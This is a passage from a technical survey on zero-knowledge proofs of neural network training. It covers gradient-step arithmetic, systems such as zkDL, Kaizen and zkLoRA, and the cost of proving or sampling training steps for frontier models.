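According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, carries its state from one step to the next and often uses random choices. Each part of the procedure needs its own commitment or check.

| Part of the procedure | What a trainer could do without a check |
|---|---|
| Training data and their order | Leave out promised data or add forbidden data |
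| Starting weights | Start from a model that someone else trained |
| Random seeds | Repeat the run until it gives a convenient model |
| Learning rate and other settings | Use different settings from those agreed |
| Forward pass and gradients | Skip part of the computation |
| Optimiser update | Skip updates or apply them in another order |
| Link between steps | Swap in different weights halfway through |

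*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system meant to catch departures from the claimed training, such as swapped samples, reordered updates and changed settings. The system can also enforce quotas on the training data.

A commitment fixes the data but does not show that they are accurate or lawfully obtained. ZkAudit, an earlier system, addresses part of this in two stages. The trainer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later ask for proofs of other properties, such as that a certain document is not in the dataset.

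### One gradient step

A training step runs the model forward, measures its error with a loss function L, and works backwards to find how each weight affects the loss. The one-neuron network with weights 3 and −2 and inputs 5 and 4 outputs 7. If the correct answer is 6 and L = ½(ŷ − 6)², where ŷ is the output, the derivative of L with respect to the output is 7 − 6 = 1. Multiplying this by each input gives the weights' gradients, 5 and 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weights are 3 − 0.05 = 2.95 and −2 − 0.04 = −2.04, and the network outputs 6.59.

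A linear layer does the same with matrices. Let X hold the inputs for n tokens with d entries each, and let W be a d×m weight matrix. The forward pass computes Y = XW. The layer after it passes back G = ∂L/∂Y, and the step computes

∂L/∂W = XᵀG,

∂L/∂X = GWᵀ,

W_new = W − η·XᵀG,

where η is the learning rate. The layer before needs ∂L/∂X to continue the backward pass. Each of the three matrix products takes n·d·m multiplications, so a training step takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass. For the GPT-2 feed-forward product from earlier, 75 million multiplications become 226 million.

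Sumcheck handles the two extra products the same way as the first. Transposing a matrix adds no work, because it only swaps the row and column variables in the matrix's multilinear extension. X, W and G each appear in two of the three products, so the prover can combine some openings.

The non-linear steps need more new work. The derivative of ReLU is 1 or 0, so the backward pass can reuse the sign bit b from the forward pass and multiply the gradient by 1 − b. Smooth activation functions need an additional lookup table for their derivatives. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps running averages of each gradient and its square, and each update takes a square root and a division for every weight. In inference, no weight needs its own lookup, and the number of lookups grows with the number of tokens.

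Training also changes the weights, so a prover can't reuse one weight commitment for months. The commitment in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on an A100. For a model with 405 billion parameters, committing to the new weights after every step would take one card about 15 hours each time. With large batches, this would be a small addition to the proving time. At FlashProve's speed of 0.56 picoseconds per parameter and token, proving the three products for a batch of a million tokens would take about 190 hours.

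### Why training needs more bits

If the one-neuron network stored its weights as whole numbers, 2.95 would round back to 3 and −2.04 to −2. Every step would start from the same weights, so the network would never learn. The 16-bit BF16 format has the same problem at a smaller scale. The next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a hundred updates of 0.001 would leave a weight of 1 unchanged when they should raise it to 1.1. Trainers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the weights, and an integer version of training needs those extra bits too.

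Weight gradients also make wrap-around harder to avoid, because each entry of XᵀG is a sum over all the tokens in a batch. With 8-bit values, a million terms can add up to about 2³⁴, well above Sable's prime of about 2³¹, so the prover has to split the sum into blocks or use a larger field. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements. It scales softmax inputs by a total factor of about 2⁶⁴ and splits each one into five digits, each with its own table of 2¹⁶ rows. The larger field provides the precision it needs, but arithmetic is slower than in a small field.

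A rounding error in inference affects one reply, but in training it enters the weights and influences every later step. This may make the finished model worse, but it doesn't weaken the proof, because an exact integer procedure still has only one correct result. Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether number formats that suit proofs preserve accuracy in training. As with inference, the trainer would have to run the integer version, because a floating-point run would produce different weights from those in the proof.

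### From logistic regression to language models

In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues published proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple method that fits one weight to each input feature. According to Peng and colleagues, the proof grows with the number of training samples but not the number of features, and the prover streams data from storage to save memory. The whole process took more than an hour for a model with about 1,000 weights, and most of that time was spent on commitments.

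*zkDL* (2023) extended such proofs to neural networks. A direct GKR proof would work through the training steps one at a time, layer by layer. In zkDL, the prover commits to extra values at each ReLU so that it can prove layers and steps in parallel. This divides the circuit's depth by the number of layers times the number of steps. Peng and colleagues report proving times of tens of seconds for networks with 10 million parameters.

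Kaizen (2024) combined a GKR-style proof of each gradient step with recursion. It took 882 seconds to prove one gradient step for VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, on a batch of 16 images. Christodoulos Pappas and Dimitrios Papadopoulos co-wrote both Kaizen and the later DeepProve paper.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | The training run | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments |
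| zkDL, 2023 | Networks with 10 million parameters | Forward and backward passes | Tens of seconds |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | One step | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | One step | 328 s |
| zkLoRA, 2025 | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | One fine-tuning step on one text | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
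| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Language models, 0.125 to 13 billion parameters | The finished model's loss on chosen text | 131 s for 13 billion parameters |

zkLoRA, which its developers later renamed VeriLoRA, scales to billions of parameters because it trains very few of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096×4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. The prover can reuse its commitment to the frozen weights and doesn't have to compute their gradients. Liao and colleagues place adapters on only one of the matrices in each attention step.

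Each zkLoRA proof covers the forward pass, backward pass and update for a single text. Liao and colleagues say the commitments cover intermediate values, so at least part of the commitment time recurs at every step. The prover allocates a total of 2.6 to 3.9 terabytes of graphics memory over a step, but it keeps the peak below 80 GB by processing the layers one at a time.

Xia and colleagues ran the public code on a 7-billion-parameter model. Opening the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 or 2,048 tokens, while opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds for 2,048. The whole proof took 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens. Checking it took 40 seconds, far longer than the 2.2 seconds Liao and colleagues reported for a model of that size.

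### Proving the result instead of the training

zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, has "proof of training" in its title but proves no training step, so it has no time per step. It proves how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. The auditor first specifies the measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token. The trainer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the text. This order prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to the test.

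Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. Softmax takes more than half of that time. The proofs are 17 to 20 MiB and take less than half a second to check. Liang and colleagues got these totals by adding up benchmarks of individual operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof of a real model could take longer.

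The method can show that fine-tuning had its intended effect. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference large enough for an auditor to check. The method could also test whether a model is fair or has memorised a document. But it cannot show which data the trainer used, how much computing power the run took or whether the trainer copied the weights from someone else, so a regulator who needs to know these things must have evidence about the run itself.

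### A long chain of identical steps

Training repeatedly applies one function, which takes the current weights, the optimiser's state and the next batch, and produces new weights and a new optimiser state. A blockchain also updates its state step by step, one block at a time, so the recursion tools built for blockchains fit this structure well. The general method is incrementally verifiable computation, which *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) traces to Paul Valiant's work in 2008. The prover keeps a short proof that the current state is correct, and updates that proof to cover each new step.

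According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), each Kaizen proof shows that the latest training step was correct and that a valid proof exists for the steps before it. The final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps.

Folding, a form of accumulation, postpones most of the checking. The prover folds each new training step into a running claim and proves only the final claim in full. *VeriSBOM* (2026) credits a system called Nova with the first folding scheme. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a similar method to combine its step proofs into one certificate. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step on two to four cards, but they don't give a model size.

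The work that recursion adds to each step depends mainly on how hard a step's proof is to check. If the added work were close to the 6% that Solberg estimated for the hashing part of a recursive Sable proof, recursion would be a small part of the work of proving training.

Another drawback of a simple chain is that each proof can't start until the previous one is finished. At Kaizen's speed, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. If the trainer has already committed to the weights after every step, many machines can prove different steps at once and merge the proofs in pairs. With 100 machines, the step proofs would take about two and a half hours.

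Recursion therefore solves the problem of proof length, but someone still has to prove all the arithmetic in each step.

### The proposal for frontier models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to avoid most of that arithmetic. Its design covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves the training run in floating point and proves random samples of it.

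Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model and procedure. During training, the graphics cards hash six arrays per layer at every step. A device on the network also hashes the traffic between machines. Without these separate hashes, a developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

An auditor can then challenge any step. The developer reloads the weights for that step, reruns it and gives the intermediate values to a zkVM. The zkVM checks that these values match the commitments and recomputes randomly chosen entries of each matrix product, using precompiles for floating-point arithmetic. With 4,605 samples, an array with 1% of its entries wrong has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of passing, while an array with only one wrong entry in 100,000 passes about 95% of the time.

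The proposal also includes a running count of the operations used, which could show that a training run stayed below a legal threshold, such as the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ operations.

Nobody has built this design, and its total overhead is an estimate. The main measured result is that forcing the training software to give repeatable results slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for 8,192. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate total training overhead at 2% to 10% and think a first deployable version would take about three years. They list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation in native floating point for a model with at least a million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign.

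Their cost estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, assumes 90 constraints per multiply-add and a million proved constraints per second on each card. A sampled proof of one step then needs 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, which would take seven hours on 1,024 cards and cost about $14,000. They estimate that an unsampled proof needs 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, but the layer sizes in their calculation give about 2.2 × 10¹⁷, which would still take seven years on the same cards.

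Some assumptions make the sampled proof look cheaper than it would probably be:

- **Batch size.** The estimate covers 2,048 tokens, while a frontier training step processes millions. Every weight gradient is a sum over all of them. For a batch of a million tokens, the sampled gradients alone would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ constraints, 14 times the whole estimate.
- **Merkle paths.** Recomputing one entry can require 16,384 inputs and as many weights, but the estimate allows only six Merkle paths per sample. A separate path for every value would take 33 times as many constraints as the multiplications. Committing to whole rows and columns would avoid most of this.
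- **Rounding.** The estimate treats a dot product as a sequence of additions with standard rounding. Nvidia's matrix units round differently, so each type of card would need its own precompile.

A design that solves these problems could still be affordable, because a single proof would cost $1.4 million even after a hundredfold increase. But the title's "is possible" claims more than the evidence so far supports.

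### What proving every step would cost

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 per hour, the training run takes 67 days and costs about $53 million. This is slightly below the published estimates of $60 million to $120 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite.

The lowest measured overhead factor for training a large language model is on the order of 1,000, which Xia and colleagues report for zkLoRA relative to running the same LoRA step without a proof. The factor would probably be higher for full training, since LoRA avoids most weight gradients and new commitments. FlashProve's lowest overhead factor for inference, 72, is an optimistic bound for training, because reaching it would require a prover to handle gradients as efficiently as an 8-bit forward pass.

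| What is proved | Overhead factor | Time on the same 16,384 cards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; training only | — | 67 days | $53 million |
| Every step, at FlashProve's inference overhead (optimistic) | 72 | 13 years | $3.8 billion |
| Every step, at zkLoRA's overhead | About 1,000 | 184 years | $53 billion |
| A random 1% of steps, at FlashProve's inference overhead (optimistic) | 0.72 | 48 days | $38 million |
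| A random 1% of steps, at zkLoRA's overhead | About 10 | 1.8 years | $530 million |
| The proposal's mix of challenges (estimated, not built) | 0.003 of a $100 million budget | 10 hours | $326,000 |

Current provers therefore cannot prove every step of a frontier run, even on the optimistic assumption, but they can already do so for short LoRA runs. At 253 seconds per step, proving a thousand steps on a 7-billion-parameter model would take about three days on one card, not counting commitments.

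### Proving a random sample of steps

Sampling is the older approach to proofs of training. In VeriML (2021), the prover commits to the inputs and outputs of training iterations and proves only the iterations that the verifier selects. zkMLaaS (2022) does the same with intermediate weights in a two-round protocol.

The proposal combines 10,000 small checks of single operations with only ten full-step proofs. If 1% of the steps were dishonest, ten full-step proofs would have about a 10% chance of catching at least one. Raising that chance to 99% would take 459 proofs, which would cost $6.4 million at the proposal's price.

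Large violations are much easier to find. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if a developer secretly trains on twice the committed data, half the steps will contain uncommitted data, so seven random checks of the inputs have a more than 99% chance of exposing this. A 10% excess requires 49 checks for the same chance. Sampling therefore works well for enforcing limits on the amount of data or computation in a declared run, but it cannot rule out another run on hidden machines.

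Random checks would probably miss a single dishonest step. A developer could train honestly for 50,000 steps, replace the weights with those of another model, then continue honestly. Every step before and after the swap would pass, and a check of 1% of the steps would miss the swap 99% of the time. A few poisoned batches would also be hard to find. Checking the optimiser update at every step would partly solve this, and it takes far less work than checking the matrix products. Adam limits how far a weight can move in one step, so a developer would have to spread the swap over many steps, and random checks would be more likely to find one of them.

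Sampling also requires storage. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 810 GB in BF16, so keeping them from each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The proposal keeps only the weights from the last 100 steps, which take 81 TB, and checks older steps by replaying the run from saved checkpoints.

Some practical evidence already suggests that committing during training adds tolerable overhead. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to the values passed between blocks of layers and later reruns randomly chosen blocks inside trusted hardware. It slowed training by 11% to 36% and stored 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 samples for a 14-billion-parameter model. Replacing the trusted hardware with zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer, but the prover would then have to prove each sampled block, with overheads roughly like those in the table.
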